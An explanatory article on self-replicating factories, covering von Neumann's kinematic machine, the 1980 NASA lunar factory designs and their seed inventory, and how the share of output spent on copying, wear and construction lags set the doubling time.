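# Self-replicating factories: the share of output spent on copying and the doubling time it gives

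## What a self-replicating factory is

A self-replicating factory is a production system that can make all or nearly all of its own equipment, including machine tools, furnaces, the robots that tend them, buildings and the power supply. Because it can add to its own capacity, a small first set of machines (the seed) could grow into a large industry with little more machinery shipped in. Much of the early engineering work concerned the Moon, where imported equipment has to arrive by rocket, while some of the newest work concerns whole economies on Earth.

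Definitions of a self-replicating system vary in strictness. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen, in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, require that it can produce exact replicas of itself, which then produce exact replicas too. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, also count factories whose successors are improved, rearranged or enlarged by engineers working by remote control, as long as the copy can make further copies. The study team proposed to check this with a "Fertility Test", in which one robot builds a second from supplied parts and the second must then build a third.

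That ability matters because it allows exponential growth, in which each year's addition is proportional to the capacity already in place. Suppose a workshop with 60 tons of equipment can make 60 tons of finished metalwork a year. If it makes only pumps, it will have made 600 tons of them after ten years. The total grows linearly because the pumps don't raise the next year's output. Now suppose the workshop instead makes lathes, furnaces and everything else it contains, and ignore wear for the moment. After a year there are two workshops. Both make copies of themselves, so there are four after two years and 1,024 after ten. If all of these then switched to pumps, they would make more than 61,000 tons in the eleventh year, about a hundred times what the ordinary workshop made in the whole decade.

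### Von Neumann's machine and its free parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine might copy itself, and he described one design, the kinematic machine, in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The machine moves about in a stockroom, or "sea", of spare parts (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Following an instruction tape, it picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, throws it back if not, and joins each correct part to the last. Once the body of the duplicate is complete, the machine copies its own tape onto the duplicate's blank one and switches the duplicate on. It thus uses the tape first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. This answers an old objection that a machine holding a full description of itself would also have to hold a description of that description, and so on without end, because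 the machine can copy the tape without having a description of it.

Von Neumann thought that a self-replicating machine might need as few as eight kinds of part, among them rigid girders, "muscles" that contract on a signal, and organs that weld or cut. A whole machine might have needed hundreds of thousands or millions of parts, and he never completed the design. In his model, the parts float past the machine ready-made. He also left out energy, planning to deal with it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. A factory on bare ground has to dig, refine and shape its materials before it can assemble anything. Freitas and Gilbreath judged that starting from raw lunar soil makes the task many orders of magnitude harder.

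Their report illustrates how little a machine may have to do to copy itself if it is given nearly finished parts. In its example, a long row of industrial robots is complete except that each lacks a single fuse. One working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. The robot has in some sense reproduced, but nearly all the difficulty lay in making the row of robots. At the opposite extreme would be a machine able to build its copy out of a hot gas of mixed atoms. Any real proposal falls somewhere between, so saying that a machine "copies itself" means little unless one knows what it starts from. *More Recent Developments*, a survey of the field since the 1960s, recounts that in 1967 the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything outside the system that the system depends on, such as raw materials, energy,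 information, prefabricated parts and tools. A replicator is more autonomous when its frame is simpler.

*First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (Bradley, 1980) describes a more down-to-earth case, a visit to a machinery maker in the small town of Muncy, Pennsylvania. The company had its own machine shop, foundry, woodworking shop, assembly space and design office, along with a toolroom that maintained the lathes and milling machines. Bradley thought that this complex, except possibly the foundry, could duplicate itself with human help. His proposed test was to list the parts of every machine in the shop. If the shop can make all of those parts, then, properly operated, it can make another shop.

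To be "properly operated", though, the shop needs someone to bring in steel and power, carry each workpiece from machine to machine, set the cutters and assemble the finished parts. Bradley suggested giving these jobs to mobile computer-controlled manipulators. The shop could mostly build these itself, but their computer chips would have to come from outside.

### Five kinds of behaviour

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish five things that a self-replicating system may do. In production, the machine makes useful output while staying the same itself, as when the workshop makes pumps. In replication, it makes a complete physical copy of itself. In growth, it adds to its own mass but keeps its original design, as when the workshop extends its shed and adds a second row of the same lathes. Evolution, in the report's sense, is an increase in complexity that comes from adding, removing or altering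 subunits, as when the workshop gains its first line for making electronics. Repair is any work the machine does on itself that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged. Repair uses output without adding capacity, and a factory that wears out fast enough will use everything it makes to repair itself.

Whether a system replicates or grows makes little difference to how fast it expands. A workshop that has grown from 60 tons to 120 has the same capacity as two of 60 tons each, provided that a ton of equipment does as much work in the large workshop as in the small ones. The NASA team drew up two designs for the Moon, a factory that builds separate, complete factories and a single seed that spreads outward as a widening disc. As the work went on, the team noticed the two designs converging. Both needed equipment for processing materials, fabricating parts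 and assembling them, and both expanded exponentially. Separate factories have other advantages, since they can reach fresh ore and a single accident will not destroy them all.

Crowding can slow either kind down. Two participants in the study, Taneja and Walsh, argued from geometry that factories packed side by side on a plane can keep doubling only for as many generations as each factory has sides. After that, the enclosed factories have no room to build, and growth becomes quadratic (proportional to the square of time), which is far slower in the long run. The report's reply was that transport channels through the complex, or a rearrangement of its interior, could keep the inner parts supplied and useful. That seems right in principle, but the channels also take up space and machinery.

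### Four quantities

A factory's replication time is the time it needs to make one complete copy of itself when it makes nothing else. The imaginary workshop has 60 tons of equipment and produces 60 tons a year, so its replication time is one year.

Suppose now that customers take half the output. The other 30 tons go into the workshop's own capacity, so its replication fraction, the share of gross output that it spends on itself, is one half. Of those 30 tons, say 6 replace equipment that wore out during the year. The remaining 24 are new. The workshop begins its second year with 84 tons of equipment and, if it carries on in the same way, its third with just under 118. Its doubling time, in which total capacity doubles once wear, delays and other uses have taken their toll, is therefore a little over two years, even though its replication time is still one. Anyone who quotes the replication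 time as if it were the doubling time will be wrong by a factor of two here, and by much more if customers take a larger share. (A short formula, which comes in the next section, connects the quantities.)

The replication fraction needs a unit, such as mass or machine hours. Half the workshop's output by mass goes into its own machines, but those 30 tons could easily take up three quarters of the machine hours, because lathe parts may need much finer cutting than pump housings. The fraction also depends on whether repairs count. Replacing worn parts takes 6 of the year's 60 tons. Of the remaining 54 tons, 24 become added capacity, which gives a net reinvestment share of 44 per cent. A workshop that used a tenth of its output on itself would have a replication fraction of 10 per cent but a net reinvestment share of zero, because repairs would take the whole tenth.

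Construction lag also lengthens the doubling time, however high the replication fraction is. A finished lathe that waits four months for its foundations and wiring makes nothing during that time.

The last of the four quantities is closure, the extent to which a factory can supply its own materials, parts, energy and control. If the workshop makes everything except the microchips in its controllers, which weigh a few kilograms out of 60 tons, it is almost perfectly closed by mass, but no copy will run until the chips arrive. Freitas and Gilbreath give the usual name for such imports, "vitamin parts", and mention ball bearings and precision instruments as other likely ones. The quantities are small at first but grow with the number of workshops. If that number doubles every year, the workshop built in the first year needs one set of chips, and those built in the tenth year need 512.

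### How the question reached NASA

In June 1979 a working group on very advanced automation met at a NASA Advisory Council workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. According to NASA's account, the group attributed the cost of large space projects to the need to carry finished machinery into space, and considered what would change if machines could reproduce from local materials. Its example was making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of landed equipment. The group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with a plant that could not replicate and less than 20 with one that could. The difference shows the effect of compounding, but it is not evidence that such a plant could be built, and nobody had designed one at that point.

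Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, had spent most of his time at Woods Hole with this group. In September he took the idea to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco, crediting it to the physicist Freeman Dyson. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he said that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon might, after 20 years of reproduction, have become an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. That annual output is a hundred thousand times the mass of the seed. If a ton of machinery makes about a ton of aluminium a year, reaching that output takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or one about every fourteen months. Frosch believed that the technology already existed and that about a decade of development would be enough. Some of his officials were less sure, and told *Omni* magazine in private that the agency had no in-depth plan for self-replicating robots.

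The plan came out of a ten-week summer study on automation, which opened at the University of Santa Clara on 23 June 1980. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems as too controversial. In the third week Frosch arrived and insisted that somebody address them. Four members, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen, then left the team studying the use of materials in space and formed their own. The study's administrative report lists this team as existing from the start, but Freitas, who was one of the four, and Merkle call that an error. The team's work came to dominate the final report, but NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund it. By June 1983 Frosch, who had left the agency, wrote that he knew of no one working seriously on the subject.

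### Why it came back

In 1980, Bradley's machine shop in Muncy could make nearly all of its own parts, but it still needed human machinists. The same is true of industry as a whole. Freitas and Gilbreath remarked that machines already reproduce themselves with human help, and that an economy that includes people can replicate too. But factories can't make workers, and a second shop adds little without a second crew. As long as every new machine needs human labour and judgement, the supply of workers limits how fast industry can replicate.

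Artificial intelligence has made it conceivable to lift that limit. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can self-replicate, would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automating research, whereas automating research alone might not. According to *AI industrial takeoff*, an analysis based on government tables of what each industry buys from the others, growth depends on how fast the economy's physical capital can reproduce itself once machines do the labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The NASA team also used a replication time of one year for its lunar seed, but it chose that figure as a working assumption, so the match does not confirm Binder's estimate.

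## How the share of output spent on copying sets the doubling time

How fast a factory like the imaginary workshop grows depends on its yearly output per unit of capacity (*a*), the replication fraction (*f*), and the fraction of its equipment that wears out in a year (*d*). The workshop's 60 tons of equipment make 60 tons of goods a year, so *a* = 1. A tenth of the equipment wears out each year, so *d* = 0.1.

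A factory with capacity K makes a·K in a year and puts f·a·K of that into its own equipment. In the same year it loses d·K to wear. Its capacity therefore changes by (f·a − d)·K a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = f·a − d

As long as f stays the same, the factory grows exponentially, and after t years it is e^(gt) times its original size, where e is about 2.718. It has doubled once gt reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

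Growth stops when f·a equals d, which makes the break-even share f = d/a. Below that share, the factory shrinks, even though it is still spending part of its output on itself. With a = 1 and d = 0.1, the results are:

| Replication fraction f | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Net reinvestment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 years | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 11% |
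| 0.1 | 0 | never | 0% |

The second row is the workshop from the previous section, which seemed to need a little over two years to double. That estimate added new equipment only once a year, whereas the equation adds it continuously, so a lathe finished in January is helping to make other lathes in February.

Economists know the same equation as the AK model. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) gives it as g = sA − δ, where s is the share of income saved and invested, A is output per unit of capital and δ is the rate of depreciation. The important assumption is that A stays constant as capital grows. Normally A would fall, because a tenth lathe adds little if there are only two machinists. The AK model avoids this by counting human skills as capital. A self-replicating factory would do so more literally, by making replacements for the machinists too, but A would still fall if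 ore, land or imported parts ran short.

Marginal Revolution's *Depreciating Capital* (2014) uses an American capital stock worth about four years of national output, and 3.75 per cent of that stock wears out each year. Annual output per unit of capital, *a*, is therefore about 0.25, and the break-even share is about 15 per cent. That share is higher than the workshop's, despite much slower wear, because each unit of capital produces much less.

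The workshop's wear rate of 10 per cent is reasonable for a factory full of machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder uses American statistics in which equipment depreciates by 10 to 20 per cent a year and structures by 2 to 4 per cent. Much of this depreciation is obsolescence, though, as when a lathe is outdated but can still cut metal.

The doubling time also depends on whether equipment wears out with time or with use. Suppose the workshop runs its machines for twice as many hours, so that a rises to 2. If all the equipment wore out with time, as a shed roof rusts, d would stay at 0.1, the break-even share would drop to 5 per cent, and a factory with f = 0.2 would double in 2.3 years. If it all wore out with use, like a cutting tool, d would double to 0.2, the break-even share would stay at 10 per cent, and the same factory would need 3.5 years. Binder thinks that passive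 structures mostly wear out with time and machines with moving parts with use.

The equation also assumes that the same fraction of machines fails each year, whatever their age. If every machine instead worked perfectly for exactly ten years, the break-even share would still be 10 per cent, but a factory with f = 0.2 would double in about 4.4 years rather than 6.9. It would double faster because most machines in a growing factory are young, so few would be reaching the end of their ten years.

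### Gross and net shares

Halving f from 1 to 0.5 cuts growth by more than half, from 0.90 to 0.40, and halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 stops growth, because wear doesn't fall when the factory spends less on itself. The workshop has to make 6 tons of replacements a year whether it spends 60 tons on itself or 12, so the whole cut comes out of new equipment. A relative cut of 1 per cent in f lowers g by about 1.1 per cent near f = 1 and by 2 per cent near f = 0.2.

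After replacing worn parts, the factory has a − d left per unit of capacity. If it spends a share n of this (the net reinvestment share) on added capacity, then g = n·(a − d), so halving n exactly halves growth. In terms of the gross share f, the net share is n = (f·a − d)/(a − d).

Econbrowser's *Criticisms of Piketty* has an example with the same a and d as the workshop. An economy has $100 of capital, produces $100 a year and loses $10 of capital to wear, which leaves $90 of net income. If it saves 10 per cent of that net income, it invests $9 on top of the $10 of replacements, so its gross investment is 19 per cent of total output. This economy would double in a little under eight years, according to the growth equation.

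The example comes from a dispute over *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Thomas Piketty predicts that wealth will rise relative to income as growth slows. He assumes that the net saving share stays constant. In *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, Krusell and Smith (2014) object that under this assumption the gross share approaches 100 per cent as growth approaches zero, leaving people with almost nothing to consume.

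Something similar could happen to a factory. Suppose poor ore cuts the workshop's a from 1 to 0.11, barely above its wear rate. A manager who still reinvests 10 per cent of net output would then spend 92 per cent of gross output on the workshop, nearly all of it on repairs. Only 8 per cent would be left for customers, even though the net share had not changed.

### Equipment that has to wait

So far, every machine has started work the moment it was finished. Suppose instead that each one waits L years for foundations, wiring and testing. The equipment that enters service today then dates from L years ago, when the factory was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL), meaning e raised to the power −gL. The machines already in service go on wearing out in the meantime, so the lag reduces only the additions:

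g = f·a·exp(−gL) − d

Because g is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by repeated substitution. With f = 1 and a lag of half a year, putting the no-lag rate of 0.90 into the right-hand side gives 0.54. Putting in 0.54 gives 0.66, putting in 0.66 gives 0.62, and the values converge on 0.63. The lag lengthens the doubling time from 0.8 to 1.1 years.

The same lag reduces growth much less in a slow-growing factory, because the factory was nearly as large half a year ago as it is now. With f = 0.5, growth falls from 0.40 to about 0.33, and with f = 0.2 it falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. The lag doesn't change the break-even share.

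Economists call such a delay "time-to-build". *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, credits Kalecki (1935) with the model in which investment becomes fully productive after a fixed time. The survey's version delays the losses from wear as well as the additions, so the workshop's growth rate would be 0.65 rather than 0.63.

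The survey also cites company data in which installing a facility took about two years on average. Binder estimates that the effective lag is roughly half the construction time, because builders commit materials throughout construction rather than all on the first day. A two-year project then has a lag of about one year, which gives the workshop a growth rate of 0.50 at f = 1 and a doubling time of 1.4 years. Using the full two years as the lag (L = 2) would lower the growth rate to 0.37, which is probably too pessimistic.

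*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) instead models the delay by letting investment take effect gradually, with some equipment starting work almost at once and the rest following over a long period. For a workshop with f = 1 and no wear, an average delay of one year cuts growth to about 62 per cent of the no-lag rate. A fixed delay of one year would cut it to 57 per cent, because no equipment would start early and begin compounding. The paper concludes that one can safely ignore the effect, given how uncertain the other quantities are. That is reasonable for judging whether growth could reach 30 per cent a year, but the one-year average delay would lengthen this workshop's doubling time from about eight months to more than thirteen.

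Lags matter more as factories become more productive, as Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Suppose the workshop, with f = 1 and its half-year lag, produces ten times as much per ton of equipment. Its growth rate rises only about fourfold, from 0.63 to 2.6, whereas without the lag it would rise elevenfold, from 0.9 to 9.9. Once the lag is long compared with the doubling time, the growth rate rises roughly with the logarithm of productivity, so faster installation may be the better investment. For the more productive workshop, halving the lag would raise g to 3.8, while doubling output per ton again would raise it to 3.5.

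The formula gives the steady growth rate, which a new factory doesn't reach immediately. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an AK economy with a construction lag has a single steady growth path and approaches it in oscillations. The seed workshop would start unevenly for the same reason. In the first half-year, it would gain no equipment and lose about 3 tons to wear, and then new equipment would begin to arrive at 60 tons a year. Its first doubling time would therefore not reliably predict later ones.

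### Whole copies and working parts

With f = 1, no wear and no installation delay, the workshop makes one complete copy of itself in a year. How soon its capacity doubles depends on whether an unfinished copy can do useful work. If a copy is useless until it is complete, the number of workshops doubles once a year.

Freitas and Merkle compare this with a factory that puts each part of the copy to work as soon as it is ready. If the year is divided into two stages, the original makes half a copy in the first six months, and that half then joins in. During the next six months, the original makes the other half, while the first half makes a quarter of a further copy. The year ends with 2.25 factories instead of 2. Three stages give 2.37 and four give 2.44, and with ever finer stages the total approaches e. In the same way, a bank that paid 100 per cent interest a year in ever smaller instalments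 would turn $1 into almost $2.72.

The difference grows with each replication time. After 20 replication times, doubling in steps gives about a million workshops, while continuous growth gives about 485 million.

The growth equation describes the continuous case. With a = 1, f = 1 and no wear, g is 1, and the doubling time is 0.69 of the replication time. The stepwise workshop has a growth rate of only 0.69 because its parts stand idle until the end of the year. They are made throughout the year, so they wait half a year on average. The lag formula with L = 0.5 gives almost the same growth rate, 0.70. Assuming one doubling per replication time therefore already accounts for this wait, and subtracting a construction lag for it would count it twice.

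A real factory would probably fall between the two. As Freitas and Merkle point out, a lathe can start work before the rest of the copy exists, but a half-built furnace can't melt anything. Even a complete lathe adds nothing if there are no extra castings for it to cut. Most of the gain comes from the first few stages. Opening the copy in two equally useful halves raises the growth rate from 0.69 to 0.81, and opening it in equally useful quarters raises it to 0.89, against a limit of 1.

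Building several copies at once slows growth if the copies work only when complete. If the workshop takes two years to build two copies side by side, there are three workshops at the end, whereas building one copy at a time would have given four. Freitas and Merkle conclude that one copy at a time is fastest unless making them in batches saves enough work. Growth is slower still if a finished copy needs another full cycle before it can start copying, and twenty cycles then yield only about ten thousand machines.

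### Tons, machine hours, energy and money

Suppose, as before, that half of the workshop's output by mass is equipment for itself, and that making this half takes three quarters of its machine hours. If the workshop made only its own equipment, it would produce 40 tons a year rather than 60, and a full copy would take eighteen months rather than a year.

Counting by mass and counting by machine time give the same doubling time, provided f and a come from the same count. By mass, f is 0.5 and a is 1, so f·a is 0.5. By machine time, f is 0.75 and a is two thirds of a copy per year, so f·a is again 0.5. After 10 per cent wear, the doubling time is 1.7 years in both cases. Combining the mass share with the eighteen-month replication time wrongly gives three years, and combining the machine-time share with a = 1 wrongly gives 1.1 years.

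Machine time is usually the best thing to count when working out how fast a factory can grow, because a busy factory runs out of machine hours first. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* uses a similar count for molecular machines. The time to make one copy is the number of basic operations needed to build it, divided by the number the machine can perform each second. Adding a second general-purpose arm therefore doesn't help if it doubles the machine's complexity as well as its speed. Specialised tools can help because they are simpler and faster, provided the machine can keep them all busy.

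Mass is the right measure for calculating how much ore a factory needs or how much cargo a rocket has to carry, but it is a poor measure of capacity. Pouring a thick concrete floor could double a factory's mass without making it more productive. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) avoids this problem by counting a factory as doubled only when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled.

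Energy also limits the growth rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so it takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than a tenth per day, which means a doubling time of at least a week, even if nothing else limits growth. If the workshop's power plant needed three years to generate the energy it took to build, the workshop's growth rate couldn't stay above a third per year. Its doubling time would be at least 2.1 years, however quickly its lathes could make more lathes. If customers took half the electricity, the minimum would be twice as long.

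Measuring in money makes it possible to add up lathes, buildings and electricity, and shows whether owners have a reason to expand, but it is a weaker guide to how fast they can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots could earn enough in six months to double their number if their owners reinvested everything. In Binder's more extreme figures, a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. But those earnings can't buy a second robot until some factory has the capacity to make one, and the price of robots' work would fall if they became plentiful.

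Prices are less of a problem in calculations that track many industries separately. If the price of steel doubles, the steel that mills sell and the steel that other industries need both double in value, so the growth rate stays the same. Binder notes that the production methods of 1963 give the same maximum growth rate in 1963 prices as in 2017 prices.

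## The lunar factory designed for NASA in 1980

The workshop in the last two sections is imaginary, so we can choose any convenient values for its output, wear and delays. The four members of the 1980 summer study who worked on self-replicating systems tried to describe a real factory for the Moon by asking what machines it would need and how much each would weigh. Of their two designs, Georg von Tiesenhausen's had separate factories and Robert Freitas's was the widening disc. The team intended both to run without people, partly because that was the harder problem. They also considered having operators on Earth control the machines remotely, or having people live in the factory and help it replicate.

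### Factories that build factories

The first design comes from a NASA memorandum by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), which also compares several patterns of growth. Machines dig up lunar soil, and a processing plant turns it into sheets, bars, ingots and castings, which go to a materials depot. A parts plant uses these materials to make every part the factory needs, whether for customers or for copies of the factory.

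The parts plant supplies two depots. The production depot receives parts for customers' goods and sends them to a facility that assembles the finished products. The replication depot receives parts for copies of the factory and stores them in lots, each set aside for a particular building site. Both depots also act as buffers, so assembly can continue for a while if the parts plant breaks down.

A system called the universal constructor builds new factories from the lots. One section stays in the original factory, while mobile constructors take the parts to the new site, put up the buildings, and install and test the machines. The original factory controls the work until the new factory has its own command system. The original then copies its instructions to the new factory and transfers control.

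Weighing what goes into each of this factory's two depots would give too low a figure for its replication fraction. As Freitas and Merkle describe the design, each factory must also make the solar panels that its copies will need, and these leave with the ordinary products before machines install them at the new sites. The error could be large, since solar power equipment makes up more than a fifth of the seed in Freitas's design.

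A field of von Tiesenhausen's factories might need tens of gigawatts, which would take tens of square kilometres of solar cells at the assumed efficiency of 15 per cent. The team ruled out a single nuclear plant as too heavy and too hard to copy. At night, generators might burn aluminium, magnesium or calcium in oxygen, using fuel the factories had made with spare capacity during the day. In one plan, examined in a later section, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making products.

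### A factory that grows at the rim

Freitas's factory starts as a 100-ton seed that unpacks itself into a circle 120 metres across, a layout that keeps the distances inside short. After other robots have levelled the ground, five paving robots melt the soil in place with focused sunlight to form a platform of basalt slabs. The factory on this platform has two identical halves, each with one sector for chemical processing, one for making parts and one for assembly.

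Mining robots, modified front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. They have to haul about 4,000 tons of soil for the factory to make 100 tons of machinery. They bring the slag back to the inner edge of the pit as landfill, and the factory later paves this ground and builds on it.

In the chemical sector, electric fields sort the soil into its minerals. Hydrofluoric acid then breaks down the minerals so that the plant can extract metals and other elements. The sector also makes the acids and other chemicals the process needs.

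*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), counts perhaps 300 basic fabrication techniques in wide use on Earth. The team thought four were probably enough for the factory to copy itself: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal from vapour, extrusion and laser machining.

A casting robot keeps a library of about a thousand templates, one for each kind of small or medium-sized part. It presses a template into wet plaster, or carves the shape if it has no template, and molten aluminium fills the mould. The robot has to work in a chamber filled with nitrogen, because the water in the plaster would boil away in a vacuum. Basalt parts need iron moulds, because plaster fails at the temperature of molten basalt. A laser then trims and polishes the castings. To make thin sheet, the factory lets aluminium vapour settle on a plaster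 form, which is easier on the Moon than on Earth because the Moon already has a vacuum. The laser slices some of the sheet into wire, which is insulated with spun basalt thread. A separate plant makes microchips.

Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots fit them together and inspect the assemblies, which mobile robots then carry either to the rim, where they become new machinery, or back inside for repairs. The three kinds of sector must grow at the same relative rate for the disc to spread evenly. A central computer, partly buried near the hub to protect it from radiation, coordinates the work.

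A thin roof of solar cells covers the whole factory, three or four metres above the floor, and grows with it. According to the appendix *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, the demand for electricity determines how wide the seed must be. The cells deliver about 150 watts per square metre, so the seed's 1.7 megawatts requires about 11,300 square metres, or a circle with a 60-metre radius. The machines need much less room. If the seed consisted of one-ton machines spread evenly over the floor, they would stand about 12 metres apart.

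The lunar night lasts about two weeks. The appendix names several ways to keep the power on through it, including batteries, flywheels and power beamed from satellites, but the team did not explore any of them in depth. In the basic design the factory stands idle whenever the Sun is down, so a year of operation takes two calendar years.

### The seed inventory

The team estimated the mass and power of a seed that can make 100 tons of its own components in a working year. These are the figures that Freitas and Gilbreath list, converted to tons and kilowatts:

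| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.08–1.15 | 0.08–20 |
| Warehouse | 1.0 | 10 |
| Transport vehicles | 1.0 | 6 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 | 40 |
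| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22.0 | none |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 | 470–11,500 |
| Nominal seed | 100 | 1,700 |

Uncertainty about the chemical plant accounts for about three quarters of the range in the seed's estimated mass and nearly all of the range in its power. The nominal power of 1.7 megawatts is much closer to the bottom of its range than to the top.

The totals also have two faults. The lowest figure for parts fabrication is 137 kilograms, but the same table lists 3 tons of electronics machinery in that sector, so the lower total must leave out the chip plant. The fabrication appendix also estimates that plant at 7 tons rather than 3.

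The larger fault is that both totals include a 22-ton solar roof, even though the heaviest seed needs 24 times as much power as the lightest. The team sized the roof for 1.7 megawatts at 8 kilograms of panels per kilowatt, which gives 13.6 tons of panels. Cables, transformers and supports bring the roof to 22 tons. The heaviest seed draws 11.5 megawatts, so it would need 92 tons of panels, raising its total weight from 146 tons to about 224. Its roof would also have to cover nearly seven times the area.

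A heavier seed takes longer to replicate, because every seed in the range makes 100 tons a year. The 63-ton seed would take about 0.63 working years to make its own mass, the 146-ton seed 1.46, and the 224-ton seed, with enough panels to run it, 2.24. In calendar time, that is between fifteen months and four and a half years.

### Where 100 tons and one year came from

Freitas and Merkle state that the study assumed both the 100-ton mass and the one-year replication time. The team therefore did not calculate the one-year figure by dividing mass by output.

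The team chose 100 tons for several reasons. NASA could plausibly land that much, since it was very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. At that size, some equipment was also approaching the point below which its mass would no longer shrink in proportion to its output. The smallest practical acid plant of this type, for example, weighs about a ton, and the design has two of 1.25 tons each. Earlier studies had proposed seeds of 15 to 107 tons for partly self-replicating lunar factories, and Freitas had proposed one of 433 tons for an interstellar mission, so 100 was a reasonable trial value. Frosch had also been using the figure in public. The team also thought a definite mass would make an unfamiliar idea easier to grasp than a list of percentages.

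The team justified the one-year replication time in a single sentence of the report, calling it a "strawman" value (a provisional figure) and citing similar reasons. But a rocket's payload has no bearing on how fast a factory works. One year is a convenient round number, and the team needed some number before it could size the machines.

The team then worked backward from that year. For the mining robots, it assumed a 40-kilometre round trip at 10 kilometres an hour, with half of each robot's time left for repairs and other jobs, which gives an eight-hour cycle. At 4,000 tons per working year, or 0.127 kilograms a second, about 3.7 tons of soil are in the cycle at any time. The team allowed 1.2 tons of robot per ton of soil, which gives the 4.4 tons in the inventory. The 40-kilometre trip is generous for a seed 120 metres across, but it would still be about right once the factory had grown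 a hundred-thousandfold and its rim was 20 kilometres from the centre.

The team calculated the casting robot's required speed in a similar way. Parts weigh about half a kilogram on average in cars and about a kilogram in aircraft, but the team cautiously assumed 100 grams, which gives a 100-ton seed a million parts. If the robot makes moulds for 100 parts at a time, it must finish 10,000 batches a year, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about 30 seconds to shape each mould. The team judged this feasible because most of the parts would be simple or would have templates, but nobody timed a robot doing it. A replication time of six months would have required a batch every 26 minutes or a second robot.

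Some machines have plenty of spare capacity. To make enough aluminium sheet for the seed's solar cells in a year, the vapour equipment has to deposit 5.7 micrometres a minute, and commercial equipment could already deposit about 50. The paving robots have no spare capacity, because all five need a full working year to lay the seed's platform.

These calculations therefore test whether a 100-ton seed that copies itself in a year is consistent with what was known about machinery, but they do not predict how fast such a factory would copy itself. The inventory contains some evidence about speed, because it estimates how much equipment is needed for a given output, but that evidence is no more reliable than the estimate of the chemical plant's mass, which is uncertain by a factor of five.

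The team was open about how rough its work was. Freitas and Gilbreath call the component figures "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle, while maintaining that it had tentatively demonstrated feasibility. To show rigorously that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and gasket and then check that the factory could make enough of each within the year. The fabrication appendix estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. The entire summer study, with its four teams, took about 10,000. The team instead took a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, pipes and bearings, and argued that its four techniques could make each kind. (The next section covers its separate calculation of whether lunar soil contains enough of each element.)

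The computing estimates were also rough, and the team thought they were probably too high. It estimated that describing the whole seed and its site would take 272 gigabits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone today. Writing software that can build, run and repair an unfamiliar factory is a much harder problem than storing its plans.

### The growth table

Freitas and Gilbreath calculate how output would grow. They set aside the first working year for unpacking the seed and assume that capacity doubles in every working year after that. After T working years there are N = 2^(T − 1) seeds, or one disc with the same capacity as N seeds. Each seed makes 100 tons a year, so total output is 100 × N tons a year.

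The text of the report, however, gives the output as 100 log₂ N. By that formula, the 512 seeds that exist after ten working years would together make 900 tons a year. The accompanying table correctly gives 51,200 tons, so the formula is wrong. The error is older than the report, because it also appears in a conference paper by Freitas and Zachary (1981).

Both publications also state that output could reach about a million tons a year in just ten years. That is about twenty times what yearly doubling gives. It comes from a second column of the table, for what the team called "fast-exponential" growth, in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. If one factory needs a year to build a copy, N factories working together need 1/N of a year. Adding up these times gives

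T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is very close to ln N + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. (OEIS's *A002387*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives tighter bounds.) Solving for N gives

N ≈ exp(T − 0.577)

After ten working years N is about 12,367, and the output is about 1.24 million tons a year.

The ten years in this claim are working years, which take twenty calendar years because the factory is idle at night. The table has separate columns for working and calendar years, but the sentence about a million tons does not distinguish between them.

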